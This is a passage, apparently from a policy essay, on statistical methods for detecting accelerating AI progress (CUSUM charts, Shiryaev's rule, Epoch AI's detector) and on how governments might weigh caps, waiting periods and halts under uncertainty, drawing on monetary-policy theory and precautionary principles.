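Here x<sub>t</sub> is the latest reading, f₀(x<sub>t</sub>) is how probable it would be under the old process, and f₁(x<sub>t</sub>) is how probable under the new one. Each reading adds the logarithm of its likelihood ratio to a running total, W. Readings that favour the old process reduce the total, but never below zero, so a long quiet spell can't offset later signs of a change. The watcher raises an alarm when W exceeds a threshold, *h*. Bourazas (2026) writes in *Statistical Process Control* that the chart signals only when "sustained deviations accumulate".

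To detect acceleration, officials should track how much capabilities grow each month, because the level of capabilities rises even at a steady pace. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), which describes the method behind Epoch AI's capability index, estimates that the best models gained about 0.55 units a year, or 0.046 a month. If monthly gains follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.046, a doubled pace would raise the average gain by one standard deviation. The logarithm in Page's formula would then simplify to *z* − ½, where *z* is the number of standard deviations by which a month's gain exceeds the old average.

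The next table applies the formula to seven invented monthly readings.

| Month | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading (*z*) | 0.3 | 1.6 | −0.4 | 1.9 | 1.2 | 2.1 | 0.8 |
| Running total (W) | 0 | 1.1 | 0.2 | 1.6 | 2.3 | 3.9 | 4.2 |

With *h* set at 4, officials would raise an alarm in month 7, even though no single reading is extraordinary and the one that triggers it is quite ordinary.

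### Speed against false alarms

According to tables published by the software company SAS, a CUSUM chart with *h* at 4 takes an average of about 8.4 readings to detect a shift of one standard deviation. If nothing has changed, a chart set to detect both rises and falls produces a false alarm about every 168 readings on average. A chart set to detect only rises, which are what matter for acceleration, produces one about every 335.

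A Shewhart chart with an alarm limit three standard deviations above average would take about 44 readings to detect the same shift, with a false alarm every 741 readings. A one-sided CUSUM chart with *h* at 5 takes about 10 readings and has a false alarm only every 931.

Each extra unit of *h* adds about two readings to the delay and makes false alarms nearly three times rarer. Much greater protection against false alarms therefore adds little delay when the shift is large compared with the noise, but even modest protection means a long delay when the shift is small. With *h* at 4, the same chart takes about 27 readings to detect a shift of half a standard deviation.

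The delay depends on how often readings arrive. If they are monthly, 8.4 readings take more than eight months. Anthropic reports that the length of task AI can complete doubles about every four months, so it would grow more than fourfold before the alarm, even with no further acceleration. If readings are weekly and equally informative, the alarm comes after about two months, when task length has grown by about 40%, but false alarms come every 6.4 years instead of every 28.

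Each weekly reading may be less informative than a monthly one, though. If four weekly readings contain as much information as one monthly reading, a doubled pace shifts each weekly reading by only half a standard deviation. A chart tuned to detect that smaller shift takes 29 weeks, or 6.6 months, with a false alarm every 14 years. Monthly data would take about seven months with the same false alarm rate. Asking a company to report the same figures more often therefore speeds up detection only slightly, whereas new kinds of measurement could speed it up a lot.

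### Starting from a probability

CUSUM doesn't produce a probability that the pace has changed, which is what the thresholds on the response ladder require. The Russian mathematician Albert Shiryaev developed a rule that does. Karunamuni and Zhang, in *Empirical Bayes Detection of a Change in Distribution*, trace it to work he published in 1963. The rule assumes that if the change has not happened yet, it has a fixed probability, ρ, of happening before the next reading. Officials then update their probability, *p*, in two steps:

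1. **Allow for a change since the last reading.** The probability rises to *q* = *p* + (1 − *p*)ρ.
2. **Take the new reading into account.** If its likelihood ratio is *L*, the new probability is *qL* / (*qL* + 1 − *q*).

These methods raise an alarm when the probability that a change has occurred passes a fixed threshold. For example, if that probability starts at 10% and the chance of a change each month is 2%, allowing for a change since the last reading raises it to 11.8%. A new reading with a likelihood ratio of 3 then raises it to about 29%. The earlier calculation with the same likelihood ratio gave 25% because it left out the first step.

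Shiryaev proved that, under these assumptions, no other rule with the same probability of a false alarm has a shorter average delay. Veeravalli and Banerjee simulated the rule for a one-standard-deviation shift that had a 1% chance of happening before each reading:

| Alarm threshold | Chance that the alarm comes too early | Average delay in readings |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 12.2% | 6.9 |
| 90% | 5.9% | 8.9 |
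| 99% | 0.6% | 13.9 |

The main difficulty is choosing ρ. Suppose a company's reports contain no useful information, so every reading has a likelihood ratio of 1. With ρ at 2% a month, an official who started at 10% would reach 29% after a year. In the fourth month, the probability would pass the 16% threshold for a waiting period. With ρ at 0.5%, it would be only 15% after a year. Veeravalli and Banerjee explain that when data are poor, the prior contains more information about the change than the observations do. The rule then mostly follows the official's original assumption.

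### What makes CUSUM the best rule in the worst case

*Procedures for Reacting to a Change in Distribution* (Lorden, 1971) compares rules without assuming a value for ρ. The watcher first sets a minimum average time between false alarms. The best rule that meets this requirement is the one with the shortest average delay in the worst case, across all possible change points and earlier readings. For CUSUM, the worst case is a change that begins when the running total is zero, as the figure of 8.4 readings assumes.

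Lorden developed the first theory of worst-case change detection, according to *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a review of his work. He showed that CUSUM's delay approaches the best possible as false alarms become rarer. *Optimal Stopping Times for Detecting Changes in Distributions* (Moustakides, 1986) later proved that CUSUM is exactly optimal. The proof covers any average time between false alarms, as *Detecting an Intermittent Change of Unknown Duration* (2022) points out, so it also applies to governments that would accept frequent false alarms in return for faster detection.

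Lorden's criterion may be too pessimistic because it assumes the earlier readings were as misleading as possible. Moshe Pollak later proposed a milder version that still assumes the worst change point but averages over the earlier readings. When false alarms are rare, CUSUM's delay is close to the best possible by that standard too.

These theorems give officials a good reason to use CUSUM if they know how the data behave before and after the change, but officials don't know either very well for AI progress.

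### Epoch AI's acceleration detector

Epoch AI has built a detector specifically for AI progress. Ho and colleagues, some of whom work at Google DeepMind, which also funded the research, started with 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests. They assumed that a model's score on a test depends on the model's capability, *C*, the test's difficulty, *D*, and a slope, α, that sets how quickly scores rise with capability:

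score = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−α(C − D)</sup>)

A model whose capability equals a test's difficulty scores 50% on it. Because many models took several of the same tests, Ho and colleagues could estimate every capability and difficulty on one scale, even for models that had no test in common.

The detector then fits two connected straight lines to the capabilities of the best models over time, with the breakpoint at the date that best fits the data. If the second line is steeper than the first by more than a set ratio, the detector reports an acceleration.

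To test the detector, Ho and colleagues simulated data for which they knew the true rate of progress. In one example, capabilities grew at 0.55 units a year until the start of 2027 and twice as fast afterwards, while new tests kept getting harder at the old pace. Each model took a random quarter of the tests. With moderate noise, the detector found the doubled pace within two to three months.

Noise affected detection time more than any other factor tested. Raising it from half to four times the baseline level made detection take 4.1 times as long on average. Detection was 27% faster when every model accelerated than when only a quarter did. A fourfold or eightfold acceleration was hardly any easier to detect than a doubling.

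The detector's big weakness is false alarms. When Ho and colleagues ran it on synthetic data with no acceleration, it detected one 38% of the time on average, with rates from 14% to 54% depending on the noise and the length of the observation period. They call the method "ad hoc" and recommend it only for flagging possible accelerations for further investigation. They suggest that methods from sequential testing, the field that includes CUSUM, might be more reliable.

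On real data, the detector put the breakpoint in April 2024. The capabilities of the best models grew by 0.352 units a year before that date and by 0.689 afterwards. This 1.95-fold increase was just below the twofold threshold, so the detector did not report an acceleration. However, the increase roughly matches the possible speed-up in 2024 that METR had noticed.

A government could have learned little about dangerous acceleration from that break. Ho and colleagues associate faster progress in this period with reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. But the fitted break came several months before the first of these models, and AI was doing far less of the research then than it does now. The analysis also used data up to late 2025, so it doesn't show how soon officials would have noticed the break.

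### How much an alarm should change the odds

Suppose an official thinks there is a 10% chance that the pace of AI progress has doubled, and that the detector would catch 90% of real doublings. In 1,000 such situations, the pace would have doubled in 100. The detector would raise an alarm in 90 of those and, at the average false positive rate of 38%, in 342 of the other 900. The pace would have doubled in 90 of the 432 situations with an alarm, or about 21%.

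| False positive rate | Likelihood ratio of an alarm | Probability after an alarm | Probability after no alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14% | 6.4 | 42% | 1.3% |
| 38% | 2.4 | 21% | 1.8% |
| 54% | 1.7 | 16% | 2.4% |

On the illustrative ladder, if every doubling were dangerous, an alarm would justify a cap at the lowest false positive rate and a waiting period at the average rate. At the highest rate, it would not quite justify a waiting period. Officials therefore need to know how noisy the data are before deciding what an alarm justifies.

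Many doublings may be harmless, which makes an alarm even weaker evidence of danger. If an official thinks a dangerous doubling has a 10% probability and a harmless one 20%, an alarm at the average false positive rate raises the probability of a dangerous one to only about 17%. The absence of an alarm is more informative, but only if the detector really catches 90% of doublings. If it catches only half, the absence of an alarm lowers a 10% probability of a doubling to about 8%.

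Running the detector repeatedly also raises the chance of a false alarm. If three checks were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 76%. Real checks share most of their data, so the chance would be lower, but still higher than for a single check. A CUSUM chart avoids this problem because its average time between false alarms already accounts for a check after every reading.

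### A threshold for each measure

Officials can keep watching the data after the first alarm, using a low threshold for a less burdensome measure and higher thresholds for more burdensome ones. The table applies five thresholds from the SAS run lengths to weekly readings. The threshold chosen for each measure is only an illustration.

| Measure | Threshold (*h*) | Weeks to detect a shift of one standard deviation | Weeks to detect half that shift | Average time between false alarms |
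|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting | 2 | 4.5 | 10 | 9 months |
| Outside evaluators | 3 | 6.4 | 17 | 2.3 years |
| Waiting period | 4 | 8.4 | 27 | 6.4 years |
| Cap on computing power | 5 | 10.4 | 38 | 18 years |
| Halt | 6 | 12.4 | 51 | 49 years |

The range of thresholds roughly fits the ladder's probabilities. Raising the probability from 5%, the level for reporting, to 68%, the level for a halt, takes evidence with a combined likelihood ratio of about 40. The natural logarithm of 40 is 3.7, close to the four units between the lowest and highest thresholds. Officials who use Shiryaev's rule can skip this conversion and compare their probability with the ladder directly.

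If the signal is strong, escalating from the first alarm to a halt takes only eight weeks. If it is half as strong, escalation takes about 41 weeks, so the milder measures would be in force for months before the evidence justified a halt. That would give evaluators time to find out whether the acceleration was dangerous.

Unlike other measures, a reporting rule has to be in place before officials start watching the data, because the reports supply that data.

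The classical theory covers only what happens up to the alarm, so it provides no rule for lifting a measure. One solution is to run a second chart with the two processes swapped, to detect a return to the old pace. Officials could then relax measures based on the same kind of evidence they used to impose them.

### Subtracting the time it takes to act

An alarm helps only if enough time remains to carry out the measure. Suppose a cap on computing power must be in force within 26 weeks of the change point to prevent serious harm. If officials would need 20 weeks to write the rules and install monitoring, the alarm must come within six weeks. With weekly data, *h* would have to be slightly below 3, giving a false alarm about every two years. If officials had already prepared the cap and could impose it in four weeks, they could raise *h* to 6 and expect a false alarm only every 49 years, and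 they would still have more than nine weeks to spare.

Preparing the cap in advance therefore reduces false alarms as well as delay. Preparation would be essential with monthly data, because even with *h* at only 2, the alarm would take about 19 weeks. The cap would then take effect around week 23 if prepared in advance, and around week 39 if not.

Officials in this position might do better to reverse the usual order by first setting the required detection delay and then looking for the rule with the fewest false alarms, as Mei (2006) does in *Sequential Change-Point Detection When Unknown Parameters Are Present in the Pre-Change Distribution*. A government could work back from the deadline for a measure to set that delay, and then decide whether it could tolerate the resulting number of false alarms. If not, it would need better data or a faster way to act.

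An average delay can also mislead officials, because some alarms will come later than average. *Detecting an Intermittent Change of Unknown Duration* warns that the usual criteria may be inappropriate if missing a fixed window causes too large a loss. If a measure would be useless after week 26, officials should ask how likely an alarm is to come in time.

Choosing a better signal can also give an earlier warning. Foo and Chang (2026), in *Coupling Precipitation Forecasting and Early Warning with Reverse-Martingale Recurrent Neural Networks*, ran CUSUM on the internal state of a rainfall-forecasting model and compared it with a standard drought index based on accumulated rainfall. With both set to average one false alarm a year, the model's internal state gave a much earlier warning than the index in Texas. The gain was smaller in Germany, very small in Turkey and almost zero in Taiwan.

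Foo and Chang suggest that an earlier warning is possible where a drought starts before the rainfall deficit appears, though they tested only one drought per region. AI test scores may lag as rainfall totals do, because they improve only after researchers find better methods and train a model with them. How much each model speeds up researchers, or how much computing power goes to AI-designed experiments, might change sooner. Nobody has yet shown that these measures give an earlier warning of acceleration.

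### Where AI data depart from the theory

CUSUM requires a baseline for normal progress, and AI has no settled one. The long-run average of 0.55 units a year would be too low a baseline if the pace since April 2024 had been 0.689. In the one-standard-deviation example, this error raises every reading by about a quarter of a standard deviation. With *h* at 4, the average time to an alarm then falls from 335 months to 77, even if the pace never changes again. Foo and Chang dealt with a similar problem by using weather records from ordinary years to set their threshold, but AI has had few ordinary years.

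The new pace is also uncertain. METR's estimate for Anthropic, for example, depended heavily on the choice of analysis. A chart designed to detect a doubling would be slow to detect a 30% increase. Veeravalli and Banerjee discuss versions of the theory for changes of unknown size, but watching for many possible changes usually makes each one slower to detect.

If acceleration sustains itself, the pace will keep changing. In the earlier illustration, self-sustaining acceleration and a lasting faster pace differed over the first six months by only 0.4 times the old pace, or 0.4 standard deviations if a doubling is a shift of one standard deviation. In the SAS tables, even a steady shift of half a standard deviation takes about 13 readings to detect if officials accept a false alarm every 77 readings. The gap would widen as self-sustaining acceleration continued, but officials with monthly data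 would probably still need most of a year to tell the two apart. A temporary speed-up may end before it triggers an alarm.

Readings don't arrive on a regular schedule either. The public gets new scores when companies release models, so a month without new scores may mean only that no company released one. In one of Ho and colleagues' simulations, about 60 models a year appeared at random times, but real releases come in clusters, and companies decide when to make them. If one important model appeared every six weeks, 8.4 readings would take almost a year. CUSUM is also exactly optimal only if scores are independent, and these aren't, because successive models share data and training methods. Regular reports on internal models would provide more readings, but they would still be related.

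Tests also become less useful as models improve. On a test with a slope of 1, a year's progress of 0.55 units raises a score of 50% by about 13 percentage points, but a score of 95% by only about two. Pooling many tests helps, but officials still need a steady supply of harder ones. Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest tests, because few models do well on them yet. The measured pace can therefore be least reliable at the frontier, where officials most need it.

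Finally, the companies being watched can influence the data. Ho and colleagues looked for signs that companies had tuned their models to particular tests. Estimated capabilities were 0.12 units higher on tests for which major companies publish scores than on other tests, or about two months of progress, but the difference was not statistically significant. This result is only mildly reassuring, because companies then had a reason to make their models look better, while the threat of a cap would give them an incentive to make models look worse.

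A company could make progress look slower by delaying a release, choosing which tests to report, or describing a result in the least alarming way that is still accurate. The small gap between 1.97 and 2, which mattered for Anthropic's own threshold, would hardly affect a CUSUM chart, because the chart adds up evidence and has no cutoff at 2. But if a company could hide half of a one-standard-deviation shift, the average wait for an alarm at the waiting-period threshold would rise from 8.4 readings to about 27. If it hid three quarters, the average wait would rise to 77. Officials could limit such distortions by having evaluators choose the tests and run them on internal models on fixed dates.

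## Whether uncertainty calls for a weaker or a stronger response

After an alarm, officials may still not know how much a cap on computing power would slow research, or how quickly the danger would grow without one. Economists have studied both kinds of uncertainty in work on interest rates. Uncertainty about how well a measure works is usually a reason to use it less, but uncertainty about how strongly a problem reinforces itself is often a reason to act earlier and more forcefully.

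The cost-loss rule can't show either effect because it uses only averages. Uncertainty matters in itself when large misses do disproportionate harm.

### Brainard's case for doing less

Suppose safeguards will be ready ten months after dangerous capabilities arrive, so officials want to delay those capabilities by ten months. A shorter delay leaves the country exposed, and a longer one needlessly holds up the benefits of AI. Let *K* be the delay they want, *x* the delay they plan for, and β the number of months they actually get for each month planned. Officials know only that β has a mean of *b* and a variance of *s*². If harm rises with the square of the miss, the expected harm is:

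E[(*K* − β*x*)²] = (*K* − *bx*)² + *s*²*x*²

The first term on the right is the average miss, squared. The second is the extra variability that the measure itself causes, which grows with *x*. The total is lowest when:

*x* = *Kb* / (*b*² + *s*²)

This result comes from Brainard (1967), *Uncertainty and the effectiveness of policy*, and economists call the weaker response *attenuation*. If *b* is 1, officials should plan for the full 10 months when they are sure of the effect, for 8 months when *s* is 0.5, and for 5 months when *s* is 1.

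For example, *s* is 0.5 if each planned month is equally likely to produce half a month or a month and a half of delay. A plan for 10 months then produces 5 or 15, so the squared miss is always 25. A plan for 8 months produces 4 or 12, for squared misses of 36 and 4, which average 20. If each planned month is equally likely to produce no delay or two months, *s* is 1 and a plan for 10 months is no better on average than doing nothing.

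Uncertainty about *K* has no such effect. Barlevy explains in *Policymaking under uncertainty* that uncertainty about outside influences doesn't change the best response if it is unrelated to uncertainty about the policy's effect. Officials who don't know how far behind the safeguards are should therefore plan around their average estimate.

Attenuation can also mean acting more gradually instead of doing less in total. Martin (1999), in *Caution and gradualism in monetary policy under uncertainty*, considers a central bank that can act again each period. A bank that removes 80% of the remaining problem each time would plan for 8 months, then 1.6, then 0.32, and so on. The total approaches 10 months if the problem would otherwise last, and is smaller if the problem fades by itself.

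### Combining measures that fail for different reasons

Brainard also found that a government should generally use all its instruments, even for a single target. Suppose a cap and a waiting period are equally unpredictable, each with an *s* of 0.5, but for unrelated reasons. The best plan is then to aim for about 4.4 months from each, which reduces the average squared miss from 20 with one instrument to 11 with both.

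Attenuation can disappear if a measure tends to work best when the problem is worst. If *C* is the covariance between *K* and β, the best plan becomes:

*x* = (*Kb* + *C*) / (*b*² + *s*²)

Suppose safeguards are equally likely to be 2 or 18 months behind, and *s* is still 0.5. Officials should plan for 8 months if the measure's effect is unrelated to the gap, 11.2 if it always works better when the gap is large, and 4.8 if it always works worse when the gap is large. Martin compares the case where the policy works better to insurance, because the policy is strongest when the bank needs it most.

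A waiting period probably has this advantage, since it slows research more when AI does more of the work. A cap might instead have less effect if dangerous acceleration came mainly from new methods that needed few chips. But officials shouldn't rely heavily on a link between a policy's effect and the size of the problem without evidence for it. Martin calls relying on such links an optimistic way to control an economy, and reports that American and British studies found little or no support for a stronger response.

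### When the problem feeds on itself

Now suppose that officials leave part of the problem unsolved, and that this remainder, *z*, becomes *az* by the next period. If *a* has a mean of *m* and a variance of *v*², the expected squared size of the problem is:

E[(*az*)²] = (*m*² + *v*²)*z*²

Uncertainty about *a* therefore increases the expected harm from any gap that officials leave. If they leave a gap of 4 months and it stays the same, the squared gap is 16. If the gap is equally likely to vanish or double, it still averages 4 months, but the squared gap is either 0 or 64, which averages 32, so the expected harm doubles.

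*Monetary Policy with Uncertain Parameters* (Söderström, 2002) applies this reasoning to inflation. If a central bank doesn't know how long inflation will persist, it may do best to respond more strongly, because doing so makes future inflation less uncertain. Uncertainty about other parts of the economy makes the best response weaker.

Pinkwart (2010), in *Uncertainty About the Persistence of Inflation*, points out that Söderström's result holds only if the bank cares about output as well as inflation. A bank that cared only about inflation would already aim to remove all the expected excess inflation, so it would have no reason to do more. But Roger Craine found in 1979 that uncertain persistence called for a stronger policy even with a single target. Pinkwart traces the disagreement to technical assumptions about which quantities vary independently.

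In *The Implications of Uncertainty for Monetary Policy*, Shuetrim and Thompson (1999) found the same tendency in a model of the Australian economy. Taking uncertainty into account led to more active policy after most kinds of shock, mainly because of uncertainty about how long the shocks would last. Brainard's model can't represent this kind of uncertainty because it covers only one period.

### Which effect is stronger

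Uncertainty about whether a cap works is uncertainty about β. Uncertainty about whether acceleration compounds, which depends on whether the returns to research effort are above 1, is uncertainty about *a*. A government facing both could minimise:

*cx*² + E[*a*²(*K* − β*x*)²]

Here officials act in the first period, and the remaining gap grows or shrinks before it does harm in the second. The term *cx*² is the cost of the delay itself. If *b* is 1 and the two uncertainties are unrelated, the best plan is:

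*x* = *AK* / [*A*(1 + *s*²) + *c*], where *A* = *m*² + *v*²

The table gives the best plan in months when *K* is 10 and both *m* and *c* are 1.

| | Gap stays the same (*v* = 0) | Gap shrinks or grows by half (*v* = 0.5) | Gap vanishes or doubles (*v* = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Effect of the measure known (*s* = 0)** | 5.0 | 5.6 | 6.7 |
| **Effect uncertain (*s* = 0.5)** | 4.4 | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| **Effect very uncertain (*s* = 1)** | 3.3 | 3.6 | 4.0 |

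With no uncertainty, officials should plan for 5 months. If *s* is 0.5 and *v* is 1, they should plan for 5.7 months, because uncertainty about compounding outweighs attenuation. If both are 1, attenuation outweighs uncertainty about compounding, and they should plan for only 4 months. When *v* is 1, the two effects cancel at an *s* of about 0.7. If *s* is 1 or more, officials should not plan for more than 5 months, however uncertain they are about compounding.

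Being able to act again strengthens the case for early action. Suppose officials can take a second measure after seeing how the gap has changed, and its effect is as unpredictable as that of the first. With no uncertainty, the best first step is 3.3 months. With *v* at 1, it is 4.7 months if *s* is 0.5 and 3.6 months if *s* is 1, both now larger than with no uncertainty. The first step should be larger because officials can't rely on an equally unpredictable measure to fix a larger problem later.

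Most of the case for early action against compounding comes from expected growth rather than uncertainty about it. If the measure's effect is known, officials can act only once, and the gap is equally likely to stay the same or triple, the best plan is 8.3 months. If the gap were certain to double, which is the same expected growth, the best plan would be 8.0 months.

### Where interest rates are a poor guide

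These calculations treat a delay that is five months too short as no worse than one that is five months too long. This may be reasonable for a central bank that narrowly misses its inflation target, but a shortfall in AI safeguards could be catastrophic. In the example where each planned month produces either half a month or a month and a half of delay, the best plan is 8 months if shortfalls and excesses count equally. It rises to the full 10 months if shortfalls count three times as heavily, and to 13.7 if they count ten times as heavily. Uncertainty about whether a cap works can therefore be a reason to make it stricter.

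The squared-error formula also assumes that getting closer to the target always helps. If any delay shorter than 10 months would fail to prevent a catastrophe, planning for 8 months would be wasteful. That plan would succeed only if each planned month produced a month and a half of delay, and in that case a plan for 6.7 months would also succeed. To be sure of success, a government would have to plan for 20 months.

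A weaker response to uncertainty works best when policymakers can make small changes and correct them later. The Banque de France quotes Jerome Powell, who compared this approach to starting with a smaller dose of a medicine whose strength is unknown. That makes sense if the patient can take more later. A government can tighten a cap every few months, but tightening it won't help if the first, weaker cap has already let a company build something dangerous.

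Central banks also have much more data. Shuetrim and Thompson estimated most of their model from more than 17 years of quarterly figures, whereas no government has capped computing power for automated AI research. Larsen and Dean's estimate that a cap would gain about a year is rough, so officials would have to guess *s*. Brainard's formula implies planning for 9.6 months if they guess 0.2 but 5 months if they guess 1, so it can't determine how strict a cap should be.

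### Planning against a hostile model

*Robust control* is a method for policymakers who can't say how likely each possibility is. Economists, notably Lars Hansen and Thomas Sargent, adapted it from engineering. The policymaker starts with a benchmark model, considers a set of similar models, and chooses the policy with the best worst-case outcome across that set (Barlevy 2010, *Robustness and Macroeconomic Policy*).

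One way to understand robust control is as a game. The government chooses a policy, *x*, and a hostile opponent then chooses the model, *M*, in which that policy does the most harm. The opponent needs some restraint, or it could always choose an absurd catastrophe. Hansen and Sargent either set a maximum distance from the benchmark model or make the opponent pay a penalty for moving away from it:

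min<sub>*x*</sub> max<sub>*M*</sub> [loss(*x*, *M*) − θ × distance(*M*)]

If θ is very high, the opponent stays close to the benchmark and the government can nearly trust its own model. A low θ leads to a policy that guards more against errors in that model.

In early applications to interest rates, robust policies were stronger than ordinary ones, but this is not a general rule. Barlevy applied the worst-case approach to Brainard's problem. If each planned month could produce between 0.1 and 1.9 months of delay, officials should plan for the full 10 months, which balances the largest possible shortfall against the largest possible excess. If the range is −0.1 to 2.1, they should do nothing, because any plan might backfire. A tiny change in the least likely part of the range can therefore change the answer from a full response to none.

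Other results are also mixed:

- Marc Giannoni studied a central bank that was unsure how much output it would lose by reducing inflation. In Barlevy's simplified version, the worst case is a large loss, so the bank protects output more and tolerates more inflation. Officials who feared that delaying AI would cost more than expected might likewise accept more risk.
- Onatski and Stock (2002), in *Robust Monetary Policy Under Model Uncertainty*, found that robust policies were stronger in most cases but not all, and depended heavily on how they described the uncertainty.
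- Tetlow and von zur Muehlen found that guarding against uncertainty of an unspecified kind called for stronger policy, but guarding against the worst mistakes about the economy's dynamics called for weaker policy.

The last result is a warning against assuming that uncertainty about how a problem develops always justifies early strength.

### Minimising regret instead of loss

The statistician Leonard Savage thought that considering only the worst case was too pessimistic. In 1951 he proposed *minimax regret*. Dominitz and Manski define the regret of an action as the difference between its result and the best result any action could have achieved in the same circumstances. Under this rule, the policymaker chooses the action with the smallest maximum regret.

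The next table applies this to the illustrative ladder, again with a loss of 1,000. Each row includes the milder measures above it.

| Measure | Total cost if the danger is absent | Total cost if the danger is real | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1,000 | 350 |
| Reporting | 1 | 981 | 331 |
| Outside evaluators | 4 | 954 | 304 |
| Waiting period | 20 | 870 | 220 |
| Cap on computing power | 80 | 730 | 80 |
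| Halt | 250 | 650 | 250 |

A government that minimises its worst loss should order a halt, which limits the loss to 650. A government that minimises regret should choose a cap, which would never leave it more than 80 worse off than the best choice would have. Neither answer depends on how likely the danger is. An official who puts the probability at 10% and minimises the average loss would choose only reporting, with or without evaluators.

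### Who chooses the worst cases

Barlevy illustrates worst-case planning with a hiker lost in a forest who knows that a long straight road is one mile away, but not in which direction. Walking a mile and then following a circle around the starting point could take up to 7.28 miles, while the route with the shortest worst case takes at most about 6.40. The hiker knows every place the road could be, but officials don't have a full list of the possibilities for AI, so they must decide which ones to include, and that choice can determine the policy.

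| What officials include | Choice that minimises the worst loss | Choice that minimises regret |
|---|---|---|
| A loss of up to 100 | Reporting or evaluators | Nothing or reporting |
| A loss of up to 1,000 | Halt | Cap |
| A loss of up to 10,000 | Halt | Halt |
| A loss of up to 1,000, and the chance that a halt lets a careless rival do a further 1,000 of harm | Cap | Cap |

The result of a worst-case analysis depends on which scenarios it includes, so supporters of a halt can argue for including a larger catastrophe, and opponents can argue for including a reckless rival. Even Koh and Sanguanmoo's adaptive speed limit, which is also a worst-case result, takes the government's own estimates of the danger as given.

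Barlevy suggests excluding models that past data would easily reject. This helps, but it still leaves a wide range of models for AI. METR's alternative analyses of Anthropic put the recent pace anywhere from barely faster than before to nearly three times as fast, and no data can yet rule out a very large loss. Dominitz and Manski recommend starting with the weakest assumptions and gradually strengthening them, or the reverse, to see how the conclusions change. Officials could publish each scenario they include or exclude, with a reason, and show which ones change the recommended measure. They should include ways restriction could fail as well as ways AI could fail.

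The economist Christopher Sims objects to using worst-case planning as a decision rule but thinks it can help people examine their beliefs. They can work out what probabilities would justify the worst-case policy and ask whether those probabilities are reasonable. On the illustrative ladder, a halt has the lowest average loss only if the probability of dangerous acceleration is above 68%. An official who puts that probability at 10% but supports a halt because of the worst case should explain why policy should be set as if it were nearly seven times as high.

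Kuester and Wieland (2005), in *Insurance Policies for Monetary Policy in the Euro Area*, did a similar exercise with four models of the European economy. Fully protecting against the worst case lowered average performance only moderately, but the probabilities that would justify doing so put heavy weight on one model. The economist Lars Svensson makes the more general criticism that very unlikely models can end up determining the policy. Barlevy replies that nobody can call the worst case unlikely without being able to assign probabilities, and concludes that the choice of method is partly a matter of taste.

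Officials who have rough probabilities but don't fully trust them can compromise by giving the worst case some extra weight. For example, if they put the probability of dangerous acceleration at 25%, the average outcome justifies a waiting period. If they base 7% of the decision on the worst case and 93% on the average, they should impose a cap instead. Justifying a halt would require a weight of about 57% on the worst case. A legislature could set this weight publicly in advance, so that officials couldn't adjust it later to fit the measure they wanted.

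## What weak, strong and catastrophic precautionary principles would require

Many laws and treaties already include the precautionary principle, a rule for acting before the evidence is complete. It grew out of German environmental policy in the 1970s, and Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, reports that versions of it appear in at least fourteen international documents. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* uses asbestos to explain its appeal. Regulators waited for proof that asbestos caused lung disease, and by the time they had it, much of the damage could no longer be prevented. Quasi-option value justifies some of this caution in economic terms, but the principle comes from law and ethics, and its versions would require very different actions from a government.

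To compare the three principles, suppose an outside evaluator reports that research at a leading AI company is moving twice as fast as before. Some experts attribute the speedup to AI, and others to extra computing power or a new training method. Informed estimates of the probability of dangerous acceleration range from 5% to 50%.

### The weak version

Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development*, agreed in 1992, is the standard weak version of the precautionary principle. Where there are threats of serious or irreversible damage, it bars states from using "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures to prevent environmental degradation.

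If the same rule covered AI, officials couldn't reject a waiting period merely because experts dispute what caused the doubling, but they could still reject it as too expensive. The weak version therefore permits every measure on the response ladder and only bars officials from treating uncertainty as a sufficient reason for inaction.

The principle requires only cost-effective measures, meaning the cheapest way to reach a given goal. On the illustrative ladder, reporting and outside evaluators are enough to avert 5% of the loss, but averting 35% requires a cap. The principle doesn't determine which goal officials should choose.

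### The strong version

In January 1998, the Science and Environmental Health Network (SEHN) convened 32 scientists, lawyers, activists and others at Wingspread, a conference centre in Wisconsin. Their statement, published in SEHN's *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle* (1998), calls for precautions when an activity raises threats of harm to health or the environment, even if cause and effect are not fully established. It also puts the burden of proof on those who propose the activity, not on the public.

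In the test case, the duty to take precautions requires governments to act, though a reporting rule might be enough. Reversing the burden of proof has a much larger effect, because a company could not automate its research until it had shown that doing so is safe.

The standard of proof then determines how long the halt lasts. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that proponents need to prove safety only to some threshold, not with certainty. If the threshold is 95%, the company barely passes on the most optimistic estimate of the danger and fails on all the others. But at a 5% probability of danger, a halt on the illustrative ladder has an expected total cost of 270, compared with 50 for doing nothing. On that ladder, a halt is worth adding only when the probability of danger is above 68%, so the company should have to show only a 32% chance that its research is safe. If the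 possible loss were 10,000 instead of 1,000, it should have to show about a 93% chance.

Reversing the burden of proof gives companies a reason to produce evidence, whereas under a rule of "safe until proven otherwise" they may prefer not to look for danger. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) also cites a 1995 opinion by Judge Weeramantry of the International Court of Justice, who thought the reversal logical because the party creating a threat often holds most of the information about it. That description fits AI companies well. However, no company can observe how fast its research would have gone without AI, so a strict burden could become a ban that companies could not lift even with honest work.

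The legal scholar Alessandra Arcuri has suggested sharing the burden of proof: those who want to restrict an activity would provide some evidence of serious or irreversible harm, and its proponents would then have to supply specified information. In the test case, the evaluator's report could meet the government's share of the burden. The company would then have to show officials the data behind the report, including anything it had redacted for the public, which is far easier to justify than a halt.

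### The catastrophic version

Sunstein opposes the strong version but supports special precautions against catastrophes. One reason, given in *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* (2006), is that people sometimes fail to appreciate how much a truly catastrophic loss adds to the expected harm. Politicians may also delay without good reason, because they would bear the burden of precautions now and the benefits would come much later. For harms that are irreversible and poorly understood, Sunstein's *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006) recommends buying an "option" to prevent them later. Reporting, evaluators and a prepared cap would all provide such an option.

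The philosopher Stephen Gardiner proposed a stricter test in *A core precautionary principle* (2006). It tells people to use maximin, the rule of choosing the option with the best worst case, if four conditions hold:

1. Nobody knows how likely the outcomes are, or the estimates are extremely insecure.
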